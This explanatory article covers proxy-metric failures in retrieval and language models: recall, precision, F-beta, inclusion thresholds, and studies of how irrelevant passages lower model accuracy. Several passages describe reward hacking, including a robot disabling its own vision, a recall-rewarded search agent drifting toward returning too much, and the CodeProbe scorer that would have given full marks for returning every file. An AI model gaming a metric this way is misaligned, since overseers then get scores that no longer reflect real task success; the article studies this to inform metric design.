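# Proxy-Metric Optimisation Failures in Machine Learning Systems

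## Proxy metrics, recall and precision

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a target, the goal they care about but cannot easily measure. For example, developers of a question-answering system want correct and useful answers but cannot check every one, so they might measure the share of known relevant documents that the system's search step finds. A proxy-metric optimisation failure occurs when developers select, tune or train a machine learning system to raise the proxy, and the proxy rises but the target stays the same or gets worse. Such failures occur in document search, benchmark tests, recommendation feeds and language models that learn from human ratings.

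### Proxies and optimisation pressure

People usually use proxies because the qualities they want from a language model, such as truthfulness or safety, have many dimensions and depend on context, and human judgements of them are expensive and noisy. Training therefore reduces these qualities to a simpler measure, often a single number. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the true objective and this measure the proxy gap. They point out that this reduction gives different behaviours the same score. For example, a flawed evaluator may rate a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally, in which case training does not favour the proof.

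How much damage a gap between the proxy and the target does depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly selection, tuning or training pushes a system toward a high score. Keeping the higher-scoring of two systems applies a little pressure, while reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it reward, can apply a great deal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) models pressure as a filter that keeps only the candidates whose proxy scores lie in the top fraction α, with pressure rising as α shrinks toward zero. When α is one half, the filter removes the plainly bad candidates. When α is one in a million, only extreme scores survive, and these can come from errors in the proxy as well as from real quality. Depending on how large those errors can get, a tighter filter may stop helping or start doing harm. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the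 proxy score still rises while the target gets worse.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reads the earlier literature as agreeing that the gap between a proxy and its target widens under optimisation pressure, and that the gap comes from the proxy, whether or not the system is trying to game the metric.

The best-known statement of the problem comes from economics. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern seen in past statistics tends to break down once somebody leans on it "for control purposes", a remark that Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, apply to prediction models whose subjects alter their own data to get a better prediction. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British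 universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Strathern's "target" is the number people aim at, which is the proxy in the vocabulary used here.)

### Retrieval and relevance

Retrieval is the task of finding the items that bear on a question in a large collection, such as web pages, a company's files or an assistant's notes on past conversations. An item is relevant if it serves the need behind the question, and matching the question's words is not enough. Suppose someone searches for "red wine white wine heart attack" to learn about health risks. A news report about a speech that had, at its heart, an attack on the wine industry contains all of those words but doesn't help. A passage like this, which looks related to the question but does not contain the answer, is called a distractor.

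Scoring a retrieval system requires deciding which items are relevant. The usual method comes from the Cranfield experiments, which established the reusable test collection, a fixed set of documents and queries with judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. Nobody can judge every document for every query, so organisers pool the top results of several systems and have human assessors judge only those, as *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) describes. A relevant document that none of the systems ranked highly may never get a label. Researchers have also tried language models as assessors, whose judgements correlate moderately to highly with human ones. Missing labels are a bigger problem outside such collections. *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (2025) notes that in a large and changing knowledge base the total number of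 relevant documents is typically unknown.

Retrieval matters to language models because their training data end at some date and leave out private or specialised material. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model answers from passages that a search step has placed in its prompt. In a simple system, software splits the documents into chunks and represents each chunk either by statistics of its words or by an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts of similar meaning. The software represents each question in the same way and picks the chunks that match it best. Many systems do this in two passes, with a first pass that uses little compute to gather a hundred or more candidates and a more careful second pass that keeps a few. The software adds these chunks to the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer.

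Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*, argue that the search step must find all the relevant documents, especially those with information the model lacks. It must also exclude irrelevant ones, because every passage in the prompt influences what the model writes, and the model may include irrelevant text in its answer. Fetching more documents helps to find the relevant ones but risks bringing in irrelevant ones too.

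A search agent is a language model that issues several searches and decides which results to keep. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the agent's actions to searching the web, fetching a page and stopping. Each search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets. The agent chooses its next action based on everything it has done and seen so far, and it finishes with an answer and a set of evidence. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) reports that some developers now train such agents directly with reinforcement learning. The amount of material a trained agent gathers and keeps can therefore be a product of the reward, whereas an engineer often sets the number of passages by hand in an ordinary RAG system.

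### Recall, precision and F-beta

Two fractions underlie most measures of retrieval quality:

Recall (R) = relevant items returned / all relevant items in the collection

Precision (P) = relevant items returned / all items returned

Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of relevant items retrieved. The denominator of recall is the number of relevant items in the collection, which is fixed, while the denominator of precision depends on how many items the system returns. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the difference in terms of errors, with precision penalising false positives (irrelevant items returned) and recall penalising false negatives (relevant items missed).

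Both fractions are undefined in some edge cases. If the collection holds nothing relevant to the question, recall is zero divided by zero. The system should then abstain, by declining to answer or returning nothing, but abstaining earns no credit under recall.

Most search systems return a ranked list, so evaluators cut the list at some position k. Recall at k is the number of relevant items among the first k results, divided by the total number of relevant items. Precision at k is the same number divided by k. If a collection holds 5 relevant documents and 3 of them appear in the first ten results, recall at 10 is 0.6 and precision at 10 is 0.3. For a given query and a fixed k, both denominators are constant, so the two scores rise and fall together. One can rise while the other falls only if the number of results returned can vary.

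The term "recall" does not always refer to the same quantity. *GEMS-RAG* (2026), which describes a RAG system for engineering standards, reports a "Recall@5" that gives a question full credit when at least one relevant chunk appears in the first five results, which others would call a hit rate. A system whose first five results include only one of five relevant chunks scores 1.0 on this metric and 0.2 on recall as defined above, so readers comparing recall figures across papers need to check which quantity each paper reports.

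There are good reasons to prefer recall for some users. Paralegals and intelligence analysts will read a lot of irrelevant material to avoid missing one document, while a casual web user wants only a good first page. Measurement can also be a reason to choose recall. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) chose it partly because the scores are easy to interpret and partly because the retriever returned fixed-size spans that were longer than the reference passages, so precision counted in words would have been low however well the retriever had done.

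Evaluators who care about both fractions often combine them in an F-beta score, which goes back to the work of C. J. van Rijsbergen in the 1970s:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The Fβ score is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, in which recall has β² times the weight of precision. Setting β to 1 weights them equally and gives the common F1 score, while setting it to 2 gives recall four times the weight of precision. At β = 0 the score equals precision, and as β grows it approaches recall. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so perfect recall cannot make up for very low precision unless β is very large.

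### Three systems compared

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 documents, 5 are relevant to a question. System A returns 5 documents, 4 of them relevant. System B returns 20, including all 5 relevant ones. System C returns the whole collection.

| System | Documents returned | Relevant among them | Recall | Precision | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
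| B | 20 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| C | 1,000 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Recall ranks B and C equal, and both above A. Ranking B above A is debatable. B found the one document that A missed but returned 15 irrelevant documents along with the 5 relevant ones, a trade that a paralegal might gladly accept. The tie between B and C is harder to defend, because C does no searching and anyone could build it without looking at the question. C is a degenerate optimum, a behaviour that earns the best possible score while defeating the metric's purpose.

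F1 and F2 both rank the systems A, B, C. A plain average of recall and precision would give C a much higher score, about 0.50. But the F-beta ranking depends on β, which someone has to choose. B overtakes A once β exceeds about 3.3, and C overtakes A once β exceeds about 28, but C stays below B at every finite β.

Ordinary accuracy, the share of documents that a system classifies correctly, has the opposite problem. When few documents are relevant, an empty result can score higher than a useful one. A system that returns nothing classifies the 995 irrelevant documents correctly and scores 99.5%, while B, which found every relevant document, scores 98.5%.

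### Omitted costs and wrong rewards

Recall does not reward irrelevant documents, even though C has a perfect score. The 980 extra documents that separate C from B neither raise nor lower recall. A metric can fail because it does not penalise something undesirable or because it rewards the wrong thing, and writers on proxy failures often treat these as the same problem.

This distinction resembles an older one in AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes two ways a designer can end up with the wrong objective. In the first, negative side effects, the objective covers one task and leaves out the rest of the environment. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. In the second, reward hacking, an easy solution satisfies the objective as written but defeats the designer's intent. A cleaning robot rewarded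 when it finds no mess might disable its own vision.

System C fits both descriptions, since it exploits an easy solution and the solution works because recall leaves something out. It is therefore clearer to classify the metric than the behaviour, by how its score changes as the harm grows. A metric omits a harm if the score stays the same however large the harm becomes, as recall does when a system returns more irrelevant documents. A metric rewards the wrong thing if the score goes up with something that nobody wanted. The reward-hacking survey by Wang and colleagues gives the example of evaluators, trained on human preferences, whose scores rise with an answer's length or authoritative tone.

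A wrong reward pushes a system directly toward a fault, whereas an omission only removes the reason to avoid it. After an omission, something else has to favour the fault, though Amodei and colleagues observe that even a tiny advantage for the task may be enough. When the metric is recall, returning one more document offers such an advantage, because the document may be relevant and can never lower the score.

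The type of failure also affects the repair. When a metric omits a cost, developers can keep what it already rewards, but they need to identify the missing harm and decide how heavily to count it. That can be hard. Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer could list and penalise every possible disruption by a robot in a rich environment. When a metric rewards the wrong thing, developers have to change what it rewards, because a penalty for some other harm leaves the bad incentive in place.

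## Why maximising recall leads to returning too much

Returning one more item can raise recall but never lower it. A relevant item adds one to the numerator, an irrelevant item adds nothing, and the denominator stays fixed. *The Relationship between Recall and Precision* (Buckland and Gey, 1994) plots recall against the number of documents retrieved. The curve starts at zero, never falls, and reaches 1.0 when the system has returned the whole collection. Returning everything, as System C did, therefore gives perfect recall however badly the system ranks documents.

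### Uncertainty about relevance

A retrieval system can at best estimate the probability p that an item is relevant. If the collection holds N relevant items, returning the item adds 1/N to recall with probability p, so expected recall rises by p/N. In a collection with 5 relevant documents, returning a document with a 1% chance of being relevant raises expected recall by 0.01/5, or 0.002. The gain is small, but returning an irrelevant document never lowers recall, so a system that maximises expected recall will return every item with p above zero.

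Maximising recall leads a system to return too much when it is unsure whether it has found every relevant document. Buckland and Gey consider a collection of 1,000 documents, 100 of them relevant, and a perfect system that returns those 100 first. Recall reaches 1.0 at the hundredth document and stays there, while precision falls from 1.0 to 0.1 as the system returns the other 900. If the system knew that it had found everything, returning more would neither raise nor lower its recall. Real systems rarely know this. Suppose that each of the last 900 documents has a one in a thousand chance of being relevant. Returning them all would find 0.9 relevant documents on average, so expected recall still rises, but the user gets 900 more documents to read for less than one relevant one.

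Most systems cap the number of results at some k, which prevents them from returning the whole collection, but the best policy for expected recall at k is still to return the k items with the highest p. If someone asks when a contract expires and only one clause gives the date, a system with k = 10 returns that clause and nine others, even when it assigns the first a 99% probability of being the right one. Precision at k does not discourage this, because it divides by k and not by the number of items returned. The system scores 0.1 whether it returns the correct clause alone or adds nine irrelevant ones.

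Longer lists also tend to contain a smaller share of relevant documents. Buckland and Gey show that precision must fall as recall rises whenever a system does consistently better than picking documents at random. A good system returns the documents most likely to be relevant first, so each later one is less likely to be relevant. At some point another document is no longer worth returning, but finding that point requires weighing the harm of returning irrelevant documents, which recall does not measure.

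### The inclusion threshold

Suppose that each relevant item returned brings a benefit b and each irrelevant item does a harm h. For a language model, h is above zero if irrelevant passages make its answers worse, as experiments have found that they can. Including an item with probability p of being relevant then has an expected value of

p × b − (1 − p) × h

which is positive when

p > h / (b + h)

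Maximising recall treats irrelevant items as harmless (h = 0), so the threshold is zero and any chance of relevance is enough to return an item. If a relevant item does nine times as much good as an irrelevant one does harm (b = 9h), the threshold is 0.1. If the good and harm are equal (b = h), the threshold is 0.5, and the system should return only items that are more likely relevant than not.

Textbooks on information retrieval derive the same rule from losses. Stanford NLP's *The PRP with retrieval costs* assigns one cost to missing a relevant document and another to returning an irrelevant one, then picks the next document by its expected cost. The case b = h corresponds to Stanford NLP's *The 1/0 loss case*, in which a system loses one point for either error. As long as both costs are positive, the document with the highest p always has the lowest expected cost, so changing the costs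 affects only where to stop, not the order of the documents. A developer whose system returns too much may therefore be able to keep its ranking and change only the cutoff.

Some evaluations have built such thresholds into their scores. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), included a task in which systems accepted or rejected news articles as they arrived. Hull and Robertson's *The TREC-8 Filtering Track Final Report* describes one score that gave 3 points for each relevant article accepted and took away 2 for each irrelevant one, which makes the threshold 2/(3 + 2), or 0.4. Another score took away only 1 point, which lowered the threshold to 0.25. NIST's *Filtering Track* describes a later version that gave 2 points for each relevant document and took away 1 for each irrelevant one, for a threshold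 of 0.33.

The table applies these thresholds to ten hypothetical candidates whose probabilities of relevance are 0.95, 0.70, 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01.

| Benefit and harm | Include if p exceeds | Candidates returned |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 (recall) | 0 | 10 |
| b = 9h | 0.10 | 5 |
| b = 3h | 0.25 | 4 |
| b = 2h | 0.33 | 3 |
| b = 1.5h | 0.40 | 3 |
| b = h | 0.50 | 2 |

Returning ten candidates instead of five adds, on average, 0.19 relevant items and 4.81 irrelevant ones. A system maximising recall would return all ten, and the next hundred as well, because irrelevant items don't lower recall.

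*A plug-in approach to maximising precision at the top*, a 2018 paper, shows that a threshold on the probability of relevance remains optimal when a cap limits the share of items a system may return. If the harm h is above zero, the system fills its k places only with candidates that pass the threshold, and may leave some empty. Only the cap limits how many items it returns when h = 0.

The formula treats every relevant item as equally valuable, although a second passage stating the same fact adds little, and every irrelevant item as equally harmful. It also assumes that the probabilities are accurate. *Beyond Ranked Lists* (2025) describes a search system that decides how many documents to return by estimating, for each query, the number of misses and false alarms at every possible cutoff. Its developers got better results after rescaling the expected number of relevant documents, which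 suggests that the original estimates were somewhat inaccurate.

Penalising irrelevant items can also make systems return too little. The TREC-8 test gave adaptive systems a written description of each topic but no example articles to learn from. With a 2-point penalty for each irrelevant article, none of these systems beat returning nothing over the whole period. With a 1-point penalty, five did. Under the 2-point penalty, a run from the company CLARITECH returned 10 articles per topic with a precision of 0.36, and a run from the University of Iowa returned 3.5 with a precision of 0.32. The CLARITECH run also had higher recall, finding 180 relevant articles to Iowa's 57, but it scored lower. Its articles lost an average of 0.2 points each, or about 2 points per topic. Iowa's lost 0.4 points each, but it returned so few that it lost only about 1.4 points per topic. Hull and Robertson concluded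 that the score penalised early mistakes too heavily for systems to learn, since most of them beat returning nothing in later years of the news archive.

### How the pressure enters in practice

Choosing settings by recall alone can produce a system that returns everything, even if nobody intended it. A developer who compares k = 5, 10, 20 and 50 will never find that recall is lower at 50 than at 20, because the top 50 results include the top 20. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) describes how a large k lay behind the headline score of MemPalace, an open-source system that stores a language model's past conversations word for word. MemPalace advertised 100% on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, but it had used k = 50, which in effect retrieved the entire conversation. At k = 10 its recall was 60.3%, or 88.9% when a language model reordered the candidates.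 The maintainers withdrew the disputed figures after an outside researcher audited them.

Other systems return every item whose similarity to the query passes a threshold. Lowering this threshold can only add items, so a developer tuning it for recall has no reason to stop. Even with a fixed threshold, the results can grow as more items are stored. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) tested rules for deciding whether a memory system should bring up a stored memory. A similarity threshold tuned to give 5% false alarms with 8 stored items gave 87% with 2,048, because every stored item is another chance for something irrelevant to pass. A rule that adjusted for the size of the store kept false alarms to 21%. The untuned rules still had high hit rates, but only because they responded almost every time, so someone who tracked only the hit rate would have missed the problem.

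A team that adopts whichever system has the highest recall will also favour systems that return more, even if none of their developers set out to exploit the metric. NIST's *Unranked Recall/Precision* warns against using recall alone or precision alone when systems control how much they return, and gives an example where even reporting both averages is not enough. A system returns 1 document for easy queries and 20,000 for hard ones. It gets near-perfect precision and very low recall on the easy queries, and the reverse on the hard ones. Both averages are about 0.5, which looks respectable even though the results are unreasonable for every query.

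Training a search agent on recall alone also tends to make it return too much. If nothing else changes, keeping an extra document never lowers the agent's reward and sometimes raises it. Over many questions, reinforcement learning therefore pushes the agent toward keeping documents. This reasoning doesn't establish how strong the push is. A tiny gain in reward may be lost in the noise of training, and a limit on prompt length or a reward that counts precision, such as an F-beta score, may push the other way.

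### The CodeProbe scorer

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example from CodeProbe, a tool Jarmak built to test coding agents on tasks drawn from the history of a software project's repository. One of the rewards in its scorer was based on recall, so an agent that returned every file would have received full marks. The project dropped this reward after one day, when the flaw was discovered.

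Jarmak describes an available exploit but does not report that any agent used it. The book also classes the episode as an illustration, not as evidence. The episode is a good example of how easily a designer can write such a reward, but it does not show how soon an agent would discover the exploit.

The replacement uses F1 to score the overlap between the agent's files and the correct set, so an agent that returns a whole repository scores near zero when few of the files are relevant, as System C did. Users can still choose the recall-based reward for individual tasks. The *codeprobe* page on PyPI also describes an "overshipping" warning for comparisons in which the losing setup scores about 0 with a recall of about 1.0, meaning that it found all the correct files but returned far too many others. Without the warning, a score near zero could look like a failure to find the correct files at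 all.

Jarmak doesn't treat F1 as a complete fix. An agent might still raise its score in unwanted ways, such as by retrieving less or tailoring its text to the evaluator. Jarmak cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues to argue that better metric design can't remove the problem entirely.

### When high recall is the right aim

Maximising recall makes good sense in the first pass of a two-pass search, because the second pass can discard irrelevant candidates but cannot recover relevant ones that it never received. Jarmak makes this point about code search, where a file left out of the candidate list cannot be inspected or edited later. In the first pass, h is only the effort of checking a candidate and discarding it. If h is 1/499 of the benefit of a relevant item, the threshold is 0.002, and a long candidate list is worth having.

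Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, use this design to find the hypothesis behind a scientific paper's main finding. In the versions with a second pass, the first pass collects 30 paragraphs, and a language model then reorders them and keeps 5. They cite earlier work suggesting that later filtering may help only if the first pass has high recall.

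Buckland and Gey add that the second pass has to search differently, since repeating the same search on a smaller set would produce the same results. It might use a slower technique, or details the first query left out, such as a document's language or date. A better second search can raise precision without losing recall, although the two still trade off within the smaller set.

This defence applies only to the candidate list. The output of the last pass goes straight to a person or a language model, so nothing reduces the harm from any irrelevant items left in it. A second pass with a fixed quota can still return too much. Koneru and colleagues' filter keeps 5 paragraphs for each paper, although the annotators marked only one core hypothesis per paper. Keeping 5 may be harmless there, but the filter cannot return fewer paragraphs when fewer would be enough.

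The same reasoning applies when a person will check the results and missing an item could have serious consequences, as in legal or medical review. The Noisy Channel's blog post *precision and recall* (2009) complained that information retrieval research emphasised precision at the expense of recall. Critics quoted in the blog's *in defense of recall* (2009) accepted that some searchers need every relevant document but denied that recall was a good measure for them. They argued that 90% recall would not reassure such a searcher any more than 80%, because the documents still missing are the ones that matter. The blog replied that finding everything is an aspiration, not a requirement. That seems right for most reviews, since each additional document found lowers the chance that a decisive one is still missing.

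In medicine, often nobody can say how large the cost of a miss is. *Adaptive Covariate Acquisition for Minimizing Total Cost of Classification* (2020) notes that the cost of a false positive is fairly easy to state, for instance as the price of an unnecessary prescription, but the cost of a death that treatment might have prevented is not. Practitioners therefore commonly require a minimum recall, such as 95%, and the paper shows how to calculate the cost of a miss that this requirement implies. For example, if reviewers can reach 95% recall only by reading every document with at least a 2% chance of being relevant, they are treating a relevant document as worth 49 times the cost of reading an irrelevant one. They can then ask whether that ratio is reasonable. With a minimum, they also know when to stop, because they can choose the smallest result set that reaches 95%.

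## How irrelevant passages harm a language model's answers

Leaving irrelevant passages out of the score can do damage because many language models do not ignore them, as experiments since 2024 show. These experiments usually give a model a question and a passage that contains the answer, then add irrelevant passages and count how many answers are still correct. The right passage stays in the prompt throughout, so recall does not change, and any loss of accuracy comes from the added text. The experiments therefore measure h, the inclusion threshold's term for the harm done by an irrelevant item. This harm varies widely. Passages on the same topic as the question lower the accuracy of even a 70-billion-parameter model by several points, while meaningless filler barely changes the average score of a recent frontier model.

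### The first experiments

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) tested four small models on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. As distractors, it used the highest-scoring search results that did not contain the answer.

With only the right passage in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered 56.4% of questions correctly. Adding one distractor lowered this to 45.9% or 42.8%, depending on the order of the two passages, a loss of up to a quarter of the correct answers. With 18 distractors, the model scored 37.8% when the right passage was next to the question and 18.0% when it was in the middle of the distractors.

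These figures give a rough value for the inclusion threshold, h / (b + h). Llama 2 answered 11.2% of the questions correctly with no passage, so the right passage raised its accuracy by about 45 points, and the first distractor lowered it by 11 to 14. The threshold is therefore about 0.2, which means that a passage with less than a one in five chance of containing the answer would do more harm than good. This estimate applies only to the first distractor. The formula uses the same value of h for every distractor, but with the right passage next to the question, the next 17 together lowered accuracy by only 5 more points.

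Cuconasu and colleagues also added passages drawn at random from Wikipedia, with mixed results, though later papers often cite them as showing that random text is harmless. When the right passage stood next to the question, Llama 2's accuracy fell to 48.6% with one random passage, then rose to 58.6% with 14. When the right passage came first, 18 random passages cut its accuracy to 34.7%. Among the other models, Falcon lost accuracy in every arrangement, while MPT gained in most of them. Random passages always did less harm than the same number of distractors.

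A better search system does not stop irrelevant passages from harming answers. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) compared BM25, which matches words, with e5, which compares embeddings, in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*. With 40 passages, recall was 0.73 for BM25 and 0.90 for e5. As they added passages from e5, the accuracy of all four language models they tested rose at first and then fell or levelled off. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or dipped slightly.

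The e5 results had higher precision and recall, so neither metric would have predicted the steeper decline. To find the cause, Jin and colleagues put one relevant passage in the prompt with varying numbers of irrelevant passages from each search system. The irrelevant passages from e5 did more harm than those from BM25 or a random draw. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well but lost accuracy when the irrelevant ones came from a search system.

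A developer who chooses the number of passages by recall may retrieve too many. In *LongRAG* (Jiang, Ma and Chen, 2024), recall, the share of questions whose answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved text, was 52.2% with 1 passage, 89.9% with 100 and 91.3% with 200. But on a sample of 200 questions, the model's answers began to get worse somewhere between 100 and 200 passages. On two other datasets, going from 100 to 200 passages lowered the answer score only slightly, from 22.6 to 21.9 and from 51.3 to 50.9.

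Longer lists also make longer prompts, so distractors may not be the only cause of this decline. Jiang and colleagues found that the models generally did best with around 30,000 tokens of retrieved text, whether it came as many short passages or a few long documents.

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Calling every passage without the answer "irrelevant" hides large differences between them. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure these differences by showing a model a question q and a single irrelevant passage p. The instructions tell the model to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining:

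DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

Amiraz and colleagues first removed any passages that stated or implied the answer, so that only irrelevant ones remained. Abstaining is therefore always the correct response. A passage scores 0 if the model is certain to abstain and 1 if it is certain to answer.

A model might also answer from memory, which would raise the score even though the passage had not misled it. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this would affect all passages for a given question similarly, so the score can still rank them. That argument is weaker for their accuracy test, which uses fixed cutoffs of above 0.8 for hard distractors and below 0.2 for weak ones. But the test supports the measure, because hard distractors did much more harm than weak ones when the prompt also contained the right passage. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered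 correctly.

| Model | Right passage only | With one weak distractor | With one hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

One hard distractor lowered the models' scores by about 6 to 11 points. Scores fell most for the three models with 3 billion parameters and least for the 70-billion-parameter model, which lost 5.9 points.

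In one example, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the right passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor describes as a popular misconception the claim that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but Falcon 3 3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

Amiraz and colleagues found that the ranking of passages by how distracting they are tends to be similar across models, and concluded that distraction is largely a property of the passage. The strength of the distraction can still depend on the model. The misconception passage scored 1.0 for Falcon 3 3B but only 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B.

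Irrelevant passages near the top of a search ranking were more distracting to the language model than those further down. Reordering the results in a second pass made the irrelevant passages at the top even more distracting. The likely reason is that irrelevant passages rank highly because they resemble good answers, and this resemblance can mislead the language model too. For a developer deciding how many passages to return, the first few irrelevant ones may do more harm than a similar number much further down.

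Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) used the same cutoffs in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* to show that standard metrics miss this difference. They gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, either all weak distractors or all hard ones. Accuracy was 5.1 to 9.1 points lower with the hard distractors. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 90.3% with weak distractors and 83.5% with hard ones.

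Both prompts contain five passages, of which the same one is relevant, so they have equal recall and a precision of 0.2. The usual rank-based metrics also score them equally. Precision penalises all irrelevant passages by the same amount, so Trappolini and colleagues propose a metric, UDCG, that also accounts for how distracting each one is.

### How an unrelated sentence weakens the right answer

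A passage on the right topic can mislead a model by suggesting a wrong answer, but unrelated text can also lower accuracy, even though it suggests no answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the models by measuring the logit of the right answer, the raw score a model gives a possible next word before turning scores into probabilities. The table shows how different sentences changed the logit of "Berlin" when they came before "The capital of Germany is".

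| Added text | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A drop of 2.3 in the logit of "Berlin" cuts its odds tenfold against any word whose logit stays the same. In this example, a sentence about computers did almost as much damage as a false statement about the capital.

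The explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to the position where it predicts the next one. Each head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among the earlier words. Kukreja and colleagues found that some heads copy words from the sentence about computers to the prediction position, even though those words are irrelevant to the question. Other heads, which search for an answer of the right type, such as a city, give little attention to the unrelated sentence. The sentence does not erase what the model has stored about Germany.

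Much of the harm that they could locate came from a small group of attention heads, which they call intrusion heads. Without the added sentence, these heads attend mainly to the question and to a marker at the start of the text. When the sentence is present, the heads shift some of their attention to it. As a result, they raise the scores of words related to computers and carry over less of the information from the question that supports "Berlin". The right answer loses support mainly through this loss of information, since what the heads take from the sentence does little to lower the score of "Berlin" directly.

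To reduce this harm, Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten attention heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added context at the prediction position. This shifted the heads' attention to the rest of the prompt. Across four tasks covering school mathematics, general knowledge and medical research, the masking recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. Masking twenty heads recovered only 31%, probably because the larger set included heads that also attend to useful context.

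They also replaced the model's internal state at the prediction position with the state from a run without the irrelevant text, which recovered 98% of the loss. This method helps locate the damage but is not useful as a repair, because it requires a copy of the prompt with the irrelevant text already removed.

The gains from masking were uneven. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two supporting passages, Llama 3.1 8B answered 68% correctly when given only those two. It scored 70% with two irrelevant passages added, 44% with four and 18% with eight. Masking raised the eight-passage score to 47% but did not change the four-passage score. On the medical questions, masking recovered 63% of the loss in the main results, but 45% in an appendix that compares all the repairs under the same conditions.

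Masking also does not distinguish useful context from irrelevant text. In another test, where each prompt contained a helpful text and an unrelated one, masking all the context lowered support for the right answer in three of five models.

Most of these experiments used models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions, but irrelevant text also affected larger models. Adding one irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems lowered the accuracy of the answer's first word from 57.8% to 40.8% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 90.0% to 84.0% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

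### When retrieval makes small models worse

Retrieval can do more harm than good in a small model, because added passages may cost it answers that it would have got right without them. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested this by first asking each model the questions with no passages. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 18.5% correctly. After Pandey added search results, it got 51.2% of those questions wrong, and it gained correct answers to only 8.0% of the questions it had missed before. The net change in accuracy, in percentage points, was

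(0.815 × 8.0) − (0.185 × 51.2) = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0

Two features of the experiment probably make retrieval look worse than it usually is. Pandey's collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, so the top five results contained the answer to 16% of the questions. Many practical systems would find the answer far more often. The first group contained only questions the model had already answered correctly, so the model's score on them could only fall, and some of that fall may be due to chance.

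The overall scores, which avoid this second problem, were also lower with passages. On 200 questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.0% with no passages and between 16.5% and 17.5% with passages from three different search methods. Telling a model to use the passages only if they helped made little difference. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 12.5% with that instruction, 12.0% when told to answer from the passages, and 19.5% with no passages.

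Better precision may not be enough for models this small. Qwen 2.5 7B failed 42% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, even when Pandey supplied a passage that contained the answer. For the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the failure rate with these passages did not differ significantly from the rate with ordinary search results. Added text seems to cause such models trouble even when it is relevant.

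*NanoKnow* (2026) repeated the design of Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) with a small model called nanochat and again found that more distractors reduced accuracy. With the right passage placed furthest from the question, accuracy fell from 44.7% with one distractor to 37.8% with four.

### Plausible distractors in larger models

Models that reason at length before answering are also vulnerable to plausible distractors. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven such models on eleven datasets covering retrieval, reasoning, safety-related behaviour and tool use. They ran each question four ways: with nothing added, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a distractor that a language model had written for that question.

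Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score of the seven models, 77.8, when nothing was added to the prompt. Its average fell to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with chat histories and 48.0 with the tailored distractors. On MultihopRAG, which requires combining several documents, the tailored distractors cut its score from 84 to 33.

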